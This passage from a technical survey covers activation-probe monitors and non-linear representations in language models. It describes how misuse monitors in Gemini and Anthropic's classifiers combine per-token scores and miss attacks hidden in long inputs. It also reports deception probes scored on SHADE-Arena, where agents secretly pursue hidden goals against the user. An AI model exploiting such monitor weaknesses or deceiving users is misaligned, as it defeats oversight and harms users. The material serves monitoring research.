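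Monitors must also raise very few false alarms. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% flags about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so the share of harmful cases caught at a fixed, low false-alarm rate is often more informative.

### One score for a whole text

At each layer, a language model computes a separate activation vector for every token. Let h(j) be the vector for token j. A monitor has to turn all n vectors into one score, and the main designs do this as follows:

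| Design | Score |
|---|---|
| Averaged linear probe | average over j of w·h(j), plus b |
| Averaged neural network | average over j of v·ReLU(A h(j)), plus b |
| Attention probe | sum over j of a(j)·(v·y(j)), with a(j) = exp(q·y(j)) / (sum over i of exp(q·y(i))) |
| Maximum probe | the largest v·y(j) |
| Rolling attention probe | the largest attention-weighted average over any 10 consecutive tokens |
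| Linear probe on several layers | w₁·h₁(j) + w₂·h₂(j) + … + b at each token, where h₁, h₂, … are the vectors from different layers |

Here y(j) is either h(j) itself or the output of a small neural network applied to h(j). The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what the token contributes. In practice, an attention or maximum probe adds up several such scores, each with its own vectors.

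Long texts affect these designs differently. Suppose one harmful token has v·y = 5 and q·y = 3, and every harmless token has v·y = −1 and q·y = 0. The plain average turns negative once there are more than five harmless tokens. The attention probe gives the harmful token exp(3) ≈ 20 times the weight of a harmless one, so its score turns negative only when there are more than 100 harmless tokens. The maximum stays at 5 however long the text is, but the chance of a false alarm grows with length. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of setting off the alarm.

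### The Gemini study

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, met this problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, using activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly all of the examples were short. The tests included conversations with several turns and requests embedded in program code, with the long harmless inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the text:

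| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, largest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
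| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The two linear rows differ only in how they combine the tokens' scores. The second takes a linear probe trained by averaging, computes a moving average of its scores along the text, and keeps the largest value. This cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%, so a linear function at each token was enough to find nearly all of them. But it also flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security, so it didn't reliably distinguish attacks from harmless text.

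Rolling attention has far fewer false alarms, but it both applies a small neural network to each token and weights the tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. On short attacks, where dilution matters less, the non-linear probes' miss rates were only four or five percentage points lower than the averaged linear probe's.

The linear probes may also have been trained with settings that did not suit them. In a separate test on public data sets, where training and test examples came from the same source, Kramár and colleagues got a median AUROC of 0.975 with an attention probe and 0.814 with their linear probe. Logistic regression, also a linear method, had reached 0.944 on the same data in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute their linear probe's low score to training settings tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters.

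False alarms on everyday requests have by far the most weight in the overall error. In the published formula, a missed attack has 2.5 times the weight of a false alarm on a harmless security question, but the reported totals match equal weights for the two. With the published weights, the averaged linear probe would have a higher error than the moving-average version (about 12% against 8%), though Flash would still have the lowest. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but its overall error is 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash. The uncertainty is large enough that this difference may not be real.

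The difference in compute is much clearer, since running a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model on the same text. Attention adds little, because the probe can keep running totals of exp(q·y(j))·(v·y(j)) and exp(q·y(j)) and divide the first by the second after each new token. Using long inputs, however, increased the compute needed for training 22-fold.

The cheapest accurate monitor combined the rolling attention probe with Flash. It used the probe's result when the score was very high or very low and sent the remaining requests, roughly 8% of the total, to Flash. Its estimated error was lower than either's alone. Google used the findings in the cyber-misuse probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini.

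### A linear monitor across layers

Anthropic's monitor is linear but covers more layers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, join the activations from several layers into one vector ψ(j) and compute w·ψ(j) + b for each token. In training, they average this score over the last M tokens so that one unusual token can't make a whole exchange count as harmful. Training also gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the decision, so the probe can score the start of an answer as harmless even if the answer later becomes harmful.

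The probe screens every exchange, both those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and ordinary traffic. It passes suspicious cases to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a language model trained as a classifier. The two together did better than either alone, which suggests that they make different mistakes. On real traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It used less than a fortieth of the computation needed by a language-model classifier that checks every exchange, and an eighth of the computation needed by a two-stage system without probes.

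### Capacity at one position and breadth of input

A simple probe can perform poorly because it underfits, meaning the function it applies at one position is too simple. It can also perform poorly because it covers too few positions or layers, which is a different problem.

Suppose one layer contains the value c + u and another contains u, where c is the concept and c and u are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A linear function of c + u can account for half of the variance in c, and no other function of c + u alone can account for more, so a neural network does no better than a linear probe on that value. But a linear probe on both layers can subtract u from c + u and recover c exactly. This improvement comes from reading both layers, so it is not evidence that the concept is encoded non-linearly.

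Using a linear probe on several layers can also hide a non-linear relation at one of them. If a later layer of the Othello network stored the product of ownership and turn directly, a linear probe on the earlier and later layers together would read a disc's colour correctly, even though the relation at the earlier layer is still non-linear.

### Polynomial probes

To test capacity alone, one can keep the input fixed and change only the function. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average the activations over all tokens of a prompt to get a single vector z, and add higher powers to the linear probe:

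P(z) = b + w·z + sum over k from 2 to 5, and over r from 1 to 64, of λ(k,r)·(u(k,r)·z)ᵏ

The squared terms can represent products of activations. For example, z₁z₂ = ¼(z₁ + z₂)² − ¼(z₁ − z₂)², so two squared terms are enough to represent the concept that had no linear part. Averaging activations across tokens before squaring limits what the probe can find. If a text has two tokens with activations 1 and −1, the average is 0 and so is its square, although the average of the squares is 1.

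The polynomial is trained one power at a time, starting with the linear part and then the squared terms, and each part is frozen before the next is added. A user can therefore stop after any power and still have a working classifier. In a model with 5,000 activations, the linear part has 5,001 parameters and each further power adds about 320,000. To save computation, the monitor stops evaluating further powers as soon as the estimated probability of harm is close enough to 0 or 1. With suitable cut-offs, this often performed as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

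Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on a collection of 86,800 harmful and harmless prompts, setting aside a fifth for validation, and tested them on a separate set of 1,700. The scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct:

| Model | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Neural network, test | Polynomial, test |
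|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beats the linear probe on all four models, but by an average of only 0.9 points on the test set. The linear probe loses 10 to 12 points between validation and test, so the change of data matters far more than the shape of the boundary. On Qwen3, the polynomial's lead shrinks from almost two points in validation to 0.04 on the test set. The average hides larger differences for some categories of harmful prompt, where the polynomial raises accuracy by up to 10%.

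### Probes for deception

The widest comparison of designs is an October 2026 study of lying. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. They trained four kinds of probe on six layers of each language model:

- The linear ensemble fits a separate linear probe to each layer, at the last token of the answer, and averages the results.
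- The neural-network ensemble does the same with 256 hidden units per layer.
- EFC (early-fusion covariance) joins the six layers at every token of the final question and answer and projects them to 64 numbers. It then uses the averages of such numbers and a measure of how they vary together across tokens.
- The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers, four times in a row.

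For unfamiliar data, the researchers used SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent works on a user's task while secretly pursuing another. After each step, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". The table gives results for the two largest models with complete figures. "Caught" is the share of steps flagged, from the first secret action onwards, at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

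| Model and measure | Linear ensemble | Neural-network ensemble | EFC | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, parameters | 43,000 | 11.0 million | 5.5 million | 8.1 million |
| Kimi K3, familiar data, AUROC | 0.923 | 0.917 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Kimi K3, SHADE-Arena, AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K3, SHADE-Arena, caught | 16.4% | 30.5% | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra, familiar data, AUROC | 0.969 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
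| Nemotron-3 Ultra, SHADE-Arena, caught | 45.6% | 39.2% | 29.1% | 29.9% |

On familiar data, the two broad probes are almost perfect for both models. On SHADE-Arena, they catch about four times as much as the linear ensemble for Kimi K3, but the linear ensemble catches the most for Nemotron-3 Ultra. Near-perfect results on familiar data therefore didn't show which design would work best elsewhere.

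The figures for familiar data probably understate how well the two ensembles perform, because they are averages over single-layer probes rather than results for the combined score. The linear probes were also still improving at the highest learning rate tried, and a different training setting raised the neural networks' AUROC for Kimi K3 from 0.917 to 0.946.

The broad probes' advantage also varied with the task. Both consistently beat the ensembles at detecting when a hint had led a model to give an answer it didn't believe. But for false statements about politically sensitive topics in China, all four designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. A probe at the last token can do well because the language model's attention layers can bring information there from earlier tokens. The added question may help by prompting the model to assess what it has just done.

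All four designs are cheaper to run than a second language model that reads the transcript. On Kimi K3, EFC caught about as many steps as GPT-6.1 Sol did by reading the text (64.5% against 65.1%), at a small fraction of the cost.

For Kimi K3, breadth probably explains much of the broad probes' lead, since the neural-network ensemble has twice as many parameters as EFC and catches less than half as much. But EFC and the axial probe are also non-linear, so separating the effect of breadth from that of capacity would require a linear probe as broad as EFC. Removing the covariance measure from EFC would leave such a probe, apart from a rescaling of the activations. If it did as well as the full EFC, there would be no need to assume a curved encoding, but if it did worse, researchers would still have to rule out overfitting and shortcuts.

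## Concepts laid out on circles, spirals and other curves

Several groups have directly mapped the shapes that concepts form in activation space, whereas comparing probes only measures how much accuracy a linear function loses. They found days of the week on a circle, numbers on a spiral, and positions in a sequence stored as the length of a vector. The circle and the spiral can be read with several linear functions per concept instead of one, but linear functions can't read a position stored as length.

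### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a layer has two activations and stores the days of the week at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. Day d is then at

(h₁, h₂) = (cos θ, sin θ), with θ = (d − 1) · 360°/7

A straight line can separate any single day from the other six. For day 1, the weighted sum is h₁, which is 1 for day 1, 0.62 for its two neighbours and less for the rest, so a threshold of 0.81 works. The same method works for the other days, so seven fitted yes-or-no probes, one for each day, will all classify the days perfectly.

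Fitting the number of the day with one linear function goes much worse. The best fit is 4 − h₁ − 2.08h₂:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate | 3.00 | 1.75 | 2.20 | 4.00 | 5.80 | 6.25 | 5.00 |

The estimate puts day 1 above days 2 and 3, and day 7 below days 5 and 6. Its R² is 0.66. For n equally spaced points the formula is

R² = 6 / ((n² − 1)·sin²(π/n))

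which gives 0.63 for twelve months and approaches 0.61 as n grows.

An explanation based on this function would be wrong too. Suppose the model's output rises steadily from day 1 to day 7. The day increases along the tangent to the circle, whose direction changes from point to point, while the linear function has one fixed direction. These two directions are less than 90 degrees apart only at days 3, 4 and 5, so the TCAV score would be 3/7 when it should be 1.

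A linear function also cannot pick out every group of days. The days on one side of a line are always neighbours on the circle, so a linear function can pick out the weekend but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday. By Cover's formula, a line can produce only 44 of the 128 ways to sort seven days into two groups.

The example separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- No single direction holds the value of the concept. This is true of the circle.
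- The concept doesn't fit into a flat subspace with few dimensions. This is false, because the circle lies in a plane.
- No linear function can read the concept. This is false for any one day, but true for the day number and for "Monday, Wednesday or Friday".

### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such shapes without choosing a concept first. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large set of directions and rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Training penalizes an autoencoder for each direction it uses, so it should cover a circle with many similar directions instead of two perpendicular ones. The researchers therefore grouped directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results.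 They found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

Two unrelated one-dimensional features would also fill a plane. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation of the axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A circle passes this test because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values. GPT-2's three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on a score that combines both conditions. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable groups.

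The researchers then tested whether models use these circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 questions right, Llama 3 8B got 29, and GPT-2 got only 8, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it. The researchers next fitted a linear map from the five main directions of variation in the activations to the point (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the day's angle on the circle. They moved this point to another day's position and replaced everything else in the activation vector with its average. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole vector for the other day. When they moved the point elsewhere in the plane, Mistral's answer mostly depended on the point's angle.

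The plots are better evidence of a circle than the fitted map, because the method that produced them didn't use the order of the days. The map is not good evidence, since it would fit well even if the analyst put the days in random order. Seven averages differ in at most six directions, so a map from five of those directions would still capture about five sixths of the variation. For twelve months, it would capture about five elevenths.

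Flat plots can also hide part of the shape. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted Mistral's days and months in three dimensions and found that both loops bend into the third. They suggest that this bending is useful to the network. For example, if a layer stores both z and z², the next layer can compute any quadratic function of z with a weighted sum. Bending also lets a flat boundary separate more sets of days from the rest. When the loop of seven days is flat, such a boundary can separate 44 of the 128 possible sets. If the days bend into a third dimension so that no four lie in one plane, it can separate 84. With six dimensions it can separate all of them, including the set of Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

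Modell and colleagues also asked whether distance along a curve matches distance in meaning. They proved that the two are proportional if the cosine similarity of nearby points depends only on how far apart their meanings are, and falls as that distance grows. GPT-2's representations of years lie along their curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the spacing is uneven. The scale log(2019 − year) fitted the spacing with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the stretch from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as the one from 1900 to 1909. They chose this scale after an evenly spaced scale had failed. They tested only the geometry and did not intervene on the model.

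### A ring or seven separate points

A plot of the seven days of the week as points on a circle doesn't show whether the model uses the arcs between them. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it does. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" lay a little closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and concluded instead that the days behave like seven separate states.

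Gupta and colleagues fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week. At layer 2 of Llama, they moved the activations around this curve in equal steps. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Wurgaft and co-authors had earlier reported smooth changes, but they intervened close to the output. Gupta and colleagues also got a smoother response when they intervened at layer 28.

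The arcs don't seem to encode the time of day either. Clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute at most. A step of the same length outside the circle's plane, in the direction from "early" to "late" or back, changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt left open which of two days it meant, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle rather than along the arc.

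A flexible concept function that returns the angle would fit the seven days perfectly, but it would also return values such as 1.5, halfway between two days, that the model does not seem to use. Seven yes-or-no functions would describe this model better.

Those seven functions work best when their outputs are compared. In web text, the surrounding words shift the activations for all seven days together. After removing this shared shift, Gupta and colleagues found that the activations for one day still scatter around their average by 0.23 of the circle's radius. If the scatter is normally distributed and the days are evenly spaced, a single line halfway between Monday and its neighbours misses about 12% of Mondays, while choosing the highest of seven linear scores is wrong less than 1% of the time. With the shared shift left in, the scatter is 0.65 and both methods miss about a third, although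 a probe on the full activations could use directions outside the plane.

Gupta and colleagues note that days are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. Part of the stepwise pattern also comes from the model's scores for the weekday names. They cite a 2026 paper by Feucht and co-authors, which found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using that circle in its calculation.

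### Numbers on a spiral

Numbers have both a size and repeating properties such as the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both in the activations of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns in the first layer's output. The clearest ones had periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the main direction of variation also rose roughly in line with the number. They combined these findings, with an added period of 100, into a generalised spiral:

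h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix that they fitted by linear regression.

To check whether the model uses this shape, they ran it on a problem with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activations for that number with the spiral's values for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the model's score for the right answer, at the best layer:

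| Task | Actual activations | Spiral | Nine main directions of variation | Powers of a, up to the ninth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| 1.5 × a | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition and subtraction, the spiral comes close to the real activations. A curve built from powers of a also has nine terms but does much worse, so the spiral's repeating part matters. A spiral fitted to the numbers in random order has no effect. For multiplication and division, the spiral does worse than the nine main directions, so it probably misses something the model uses there.

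Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the language model GPT-J adds numbers by rotation, like the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, 37 is at 0.7 of a turn and 25 is at 0.5. Together they make 1.2 turns, which ends at the same point as 0.2, the position of numbers ending in 2, such as the answer, 62. Rotation requires multiplying activations together, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and a weighted sum of the activations cannot compute these products. They found parts of GPT-J that produce the spiral for the sum, but they couldn't isolate the rotation step.

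Linear functions can recover much of the information in the spiral, despite its shape. The number a is one of the spiral's terms, so a weighted sum can recover it if the columns of C are independent. Whether a is even is also a linear function of the spiral, since cos(πa) is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. A linear function of the circle with period 10 predicts the last digit, as a number from 0 to 9, with an R² of only 0.63. Adding the periods 5 and 2 raises this to 0.84, another case in which extra dimensions make a curved relation more nearly linear.

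In principle, a model could add two numbers without circles by taking a weighted sum of their sizes, but Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the linear part is too noisy for exact addition. A linear probe with an R² of 0.99 on the numbers from 0 to 99 would typically be off by about 3, which is accurate enough for comparing sizes but not for exact addition.

### Position stored by magnitude

Circles and spirals fit into a few dimensions that a linear map can isolate. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that can't be isolated this way. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. A GRU is an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and stores all its memory in a single vector.

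In the smallest networks, each symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its length indicates its position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. A version with one activation and two symbols shows the principle. Let A be +1 and B be −1, and multiply the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.5 and the third by 0.25 before adding them up:

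| Sequence | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.25 | −1.75 |

The sign of h gives the first symbol, so a linear function reads it perfectly. The second symbol alternates between A and B as h increases, so a single threshold on h can classify at most six of the eight sequences correctly, and at most five for the third symbol. A decoder that works in steps can recover all three symbols. For ABB, it reads A from the positive sign, subtracts 1 to get −0.75, reads B, adds 0.5 to get −0.25, and reads B again.

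Csordás and colleagues tested this by trying to change stored symbols. First they looked for a separate flat subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and swapped its contents with those from another sequence. For the onion version, they added the difference between two symbols' directions, scaled to suit the position. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence:

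| Size of the memory vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion method also works on the large networks, which have a linear subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. The evidence that the small networks use one also depends on the failure of the linear methods. Small size alone doesn't explain that failure, because the linear methods succeeded on small networks that didn't receive their own previous output as input.

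At size 64, a linear probe and a neural network that each predicted the whole sequence at once both failed to decode the onion, while a probe that peeled off one symbol at a time was 98% accurate. The researchers conclude that only stepwise decoding can work, but their test shows just that this particular neural network failed. A small network can represent the rule in the example with one activation, where the second symbol is A when h is above 1 or between −1 and 0. Still, a linear probe and a flexible one both failed on information that the probed network uses.

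It is unclear how far this finding extends. Csordás and colleagues found the onion code only in small GRUs on one artificial task, and the code suits memories that a network reads out in order. They suspect that large language models are also under pressure to compress, since these models have far more features than dimensions, but they did not test any.

### Centroids

Lee and colleagues' survey also lists a non-linear encoding called "centroid affinity", which Walker and co-authors reported in 2025 for the image model DINOv2 and the language model GPT2-Large. In a follow-up, *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) define a centroid by how part of the network responds to its input, not as the centre of a cluster, as the name might suggest. For each input activation, they add up the rates at which that part's outputs change with it. If two outputs have the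 gradients (2, −1) and (1, 3), the centroid is (3, 2). They hypothesise that features are linear directions among these centroids.

A linear function of the centroid can be a non-linear function of the activations. Suppose the next layers take one activation h and compute ReLU(h + 1) − ReLU(h − 1). The slope of this function is 1 between −1 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. A threshold on the centroid can therefore pick out the middle range, which no single threshold on h can do.

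In a trained ResNet50, Walker and colleagues found that the centroids for pictures of two different textures separated along straight directions. This doesn't show that a linear function of the activations would have failed on the same textures. They even argue that if a ReLU network treats two features differently, a flat boundary must separate the two features' activations at some layer. On this evidence, centroids are another place to look for linear structure, not a counterexample to it. Centroids consist of gradients, so they describe how the output responds to small changes, which may differ from what happens when activations are replaced.

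### One linear function, several, or none

For the other three encodings, the answer depends on what the analyst wants to read:

| Encoding | One linear function reads | Several linear functions read | A non-linear step is necessary for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days on a flat circle | one day, or a run of neighbouring days | which of the seven days it is | the day as a number |
| Numbers on a spiral | size, even or odd | the position on each circle | the last digit as a number |
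| Symbols stored by magnitude | the first symbol | no further symbols | every later symbol |

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis reply that a circle is still linear, because it lies in a plane and adds to the network's other features like any direction. Engels and colleagues accept this. They first called their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* and later added "One-Dimensionally" to the title. Modell and colleagues write the broader version of the hypothesis as

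h = sum over the features f that are present of ρ(f)·v(f), with v(f) in a subspace V(f)

where ρ(f) is the strength of the feature and v(f), a vector of length one, holds its value. The reply is correct about how features add up. But v(f) can trace any curve within its subspace, so this form of the hypothesis doesn't imply that a weighted sum can read the value. It also needs a limit on the size of V(f), because any encoding at all fits into a subspace with as many dimensions as the layer. The onion code conflicts even with this broader version, since all the positions share the same directions and differ only in scale.

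None of these findings contradicts the weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are linear. Lee and colleagues add that supporting evidence doesn't accumulate in the usual way, because earlier results may not hold in a new model's activation space. Their definition allows W·h + b to return several numbers at once. For the seven days, it can then predict (cos θ, sin θ) with zero error, while predicting the numbers 1 to 7 leaves a third of the variation unexplained. Whether the same activations count as linear therefore depends on how the analyst encodes the day.

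## What changing the activations shows about linear and non-linear encoding

A probe can show that a layer contains a concept, but only an intervention on the activations can test whether later layers use it. An intervention needs a rule for changing the concept, and every rule assumes something about how the network stores it. For example, adding the same vector to the activations for every input assumes that the concept increases in the same direction everywhere. If an intervention fails, the network may not use the concept, or the rule's assumption about how it is stored may be wrong. If a very flexible rule succeeds, the rule itself may have performed computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

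### Adding a direction

A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. The usual one is a difference of averages:

d = (average of h over examples with the behaviour) − (average of h over examples without it)

h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength. Apart from its length, d is a simple kind of CAV. According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues showed that the direction for measuring a concept and the direction for changing it coincide under a suitable definition of the angle between vectors, but only for the last layer.

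Steering works on average for many behaviours, but on some inputs it does nothing or has the opposite effect. To find out why, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. Each training pair has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, so each pair has its own difference in activations. Two measures predicted which behaviours would respond reliably:

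- Directional agreement is the cosine similarity between the pairs' differences and the steering vector.
- Separability is the distance between the two groups along the steering vector, relative to their spread.

Braun also compared seven types of training prompt. For the same behaviour, different types produced vectors with different directions, but the vectors worked about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to change with one vector tended to be hard to change with the others, so the unreliability seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the wording of the prompts.

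Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The colour of an Othello disc is an extreme case, because colour is the product of ownership and turn. Turning a white disc black raises the ownership value when black is to move and lowers it when white is to move. These differences average to zero, and a step along the ownership direction moves the disc towards black in half the positions and towards white in the rest.

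Directional agreement can be low even without curvature. Suppose every difference consists of the same vector of length 1 plus unrelated variation of length 3, spread evenly over 4,096 activations. The cosine with the shared vector is only about 1/√10 = 0.32. But the variation along any one direction is about 3/√4,096 = 0.05, so all the pairs differ by almost the same amount along the shared vector, and a linear function is enough. Low separability is also ambiguous, because it occurs when the concept is absent from the layer too. A low value on either measure is a useful sign that steering may fail, but finding the reason also requires a flexible probe.

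### The probe gap

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test to run before steering. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to the activations of an earlier layer. The first score, A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the correct next token comes out on top. For the second score, A_mlp, a small neural network f with 512 hidden units first corrects the activations to h + f(h), and the same output layer then reads the result. The difference is the probe gap:

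probe gap = A_mlp − A_lin

These are the best scores at any layer of Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers:

| Prompts | Example | A_lin | A_mlp | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, | 0.711 | 0.954 | 0.243 |
| Arithmetic | 2 + 5 = | 0.686 | 0.904 | 0.218 |
| Word changes | The opposite of hot is | 0.512 | 0.647 | 0.135 |
| Analogies | hot is to cold as big is to | 0.451 | 0.629 | 0.177 |
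| Geography | Paris is the capital of | 0.280 | 1.000 | 0.720 |

A_lin is the main predictor of how well steering works. In each of five models, its peak value had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest rise in the target token's probability, across 24 concepts with two possible answers each. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with an A_lin near zero, which hardly responded to steering. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three of the models, but only about 0.5 in the other two. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a "Paris" direction at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, but adding it at the middle layer, where people usually steer, had no effect.

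Billa distinguishes three cases. If A_mlp is low, the layer doesn't represent the concept and no steering method can work. If A_lin is high, the difference of averages works. If A_mlp is high but A_lin is low, the layer encodes the concept non-linearly, so the difference of averages fails but other methods might succeed.

The third reading doesn't follow from the definition, because the baseline is the model's output layer, not a linear probe trained on the concept. Suppose the output layer outputs "yes" when h₁ is positive and "no" otherwise. At some earlier layer, h₁ is noise and the sign of h₂ gives the right answer. The logit lens is right half the time, and a correction network that copies h₂ into h₁ is always right, so the probe gap is 0.5. But a linear probe that uses h₂ is also always right. The whole gap in this example comes from linearly encoded information that the output layer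 doesn't use.

The study's results suggest that this happens in practice. A trained logistic regression probe was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including the first 16, where A_lin was zero for all five kinds of prompt. Adding a tuned lens, a learned linear correction before the output layer, raised the geography score at layer 22 from 0.260 to 0.698. Billa takes the remaining gap as confirmation of non-linear encoding. But Billa trained the correction on general web text, so a linear function fitted to the concept might close more of the gap. A_mlp may also be too high, because the published formula averages over all the prompts, including the 80% used to train the small network.

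The failure of steering in early layers, whatever its cause, shows that accurate linear readout doesn't guarantee control. Billa explains the failure by treating the effect of steering as the output layer applied to d alone. If this doesn't increase the target token's score relative to other tokens, steering can't raise its probability. This approximation leaves out the layers in between, which can turn one direction into another. That may be why steering towards refusal worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model. A_lin also failed to predict the effect of steering for two concepts. For odd and even numbers, A_lin was 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.003, because the steering vector didn't point towards the word "odd". For gender, A_lin was 0.50, but the rise was only 0.012. Billa attributes the small rise to the probability of "she" already being about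 0.4, although that leaves plenty of room for an increase.

### Erasing a concept with a linear guarantee

Researchers can also remove a concept from the activations and see what the network can no longer do. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) explains that some methods, such as RLACE, train an eraser against a linear predictor that is itself trained to recover the concept. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and co-authors, replaces this training with a formula. The formula makes the smallest change to the activations that leaves zero covariance between them and the concept.

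For a yes-or-no concept the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − δ · [w·(h − μ)] / (w·δ)

where μ is the average activation vector, δ is the difference between the averages of the two groups, and w holds the weights of the best least-squares probe. The probe measures how much of the concept is present, and the formula subtracts that amount along δ. Suppose h₁ = z + n and h₂ = n, where z is +1 or −1 for the concept and n is unrelated noise. Then w = (1, −1), δ = (2, 0), and the edited vector is (n, n), which has lost the concept but kept the noise. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for such a concept, after a rescaling that makes the activations uncorrelated.

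After the edit, no linear function predicts the concept better than a constant does under squared error, logistic loss or any other convex loss. Both groups now have the same average activations, so a linear function's average prediction is the same for both. With a convex loss, replacing each group's predictions with their average can't increase the loss, so always predicting that average does at least as well as using the linear function.

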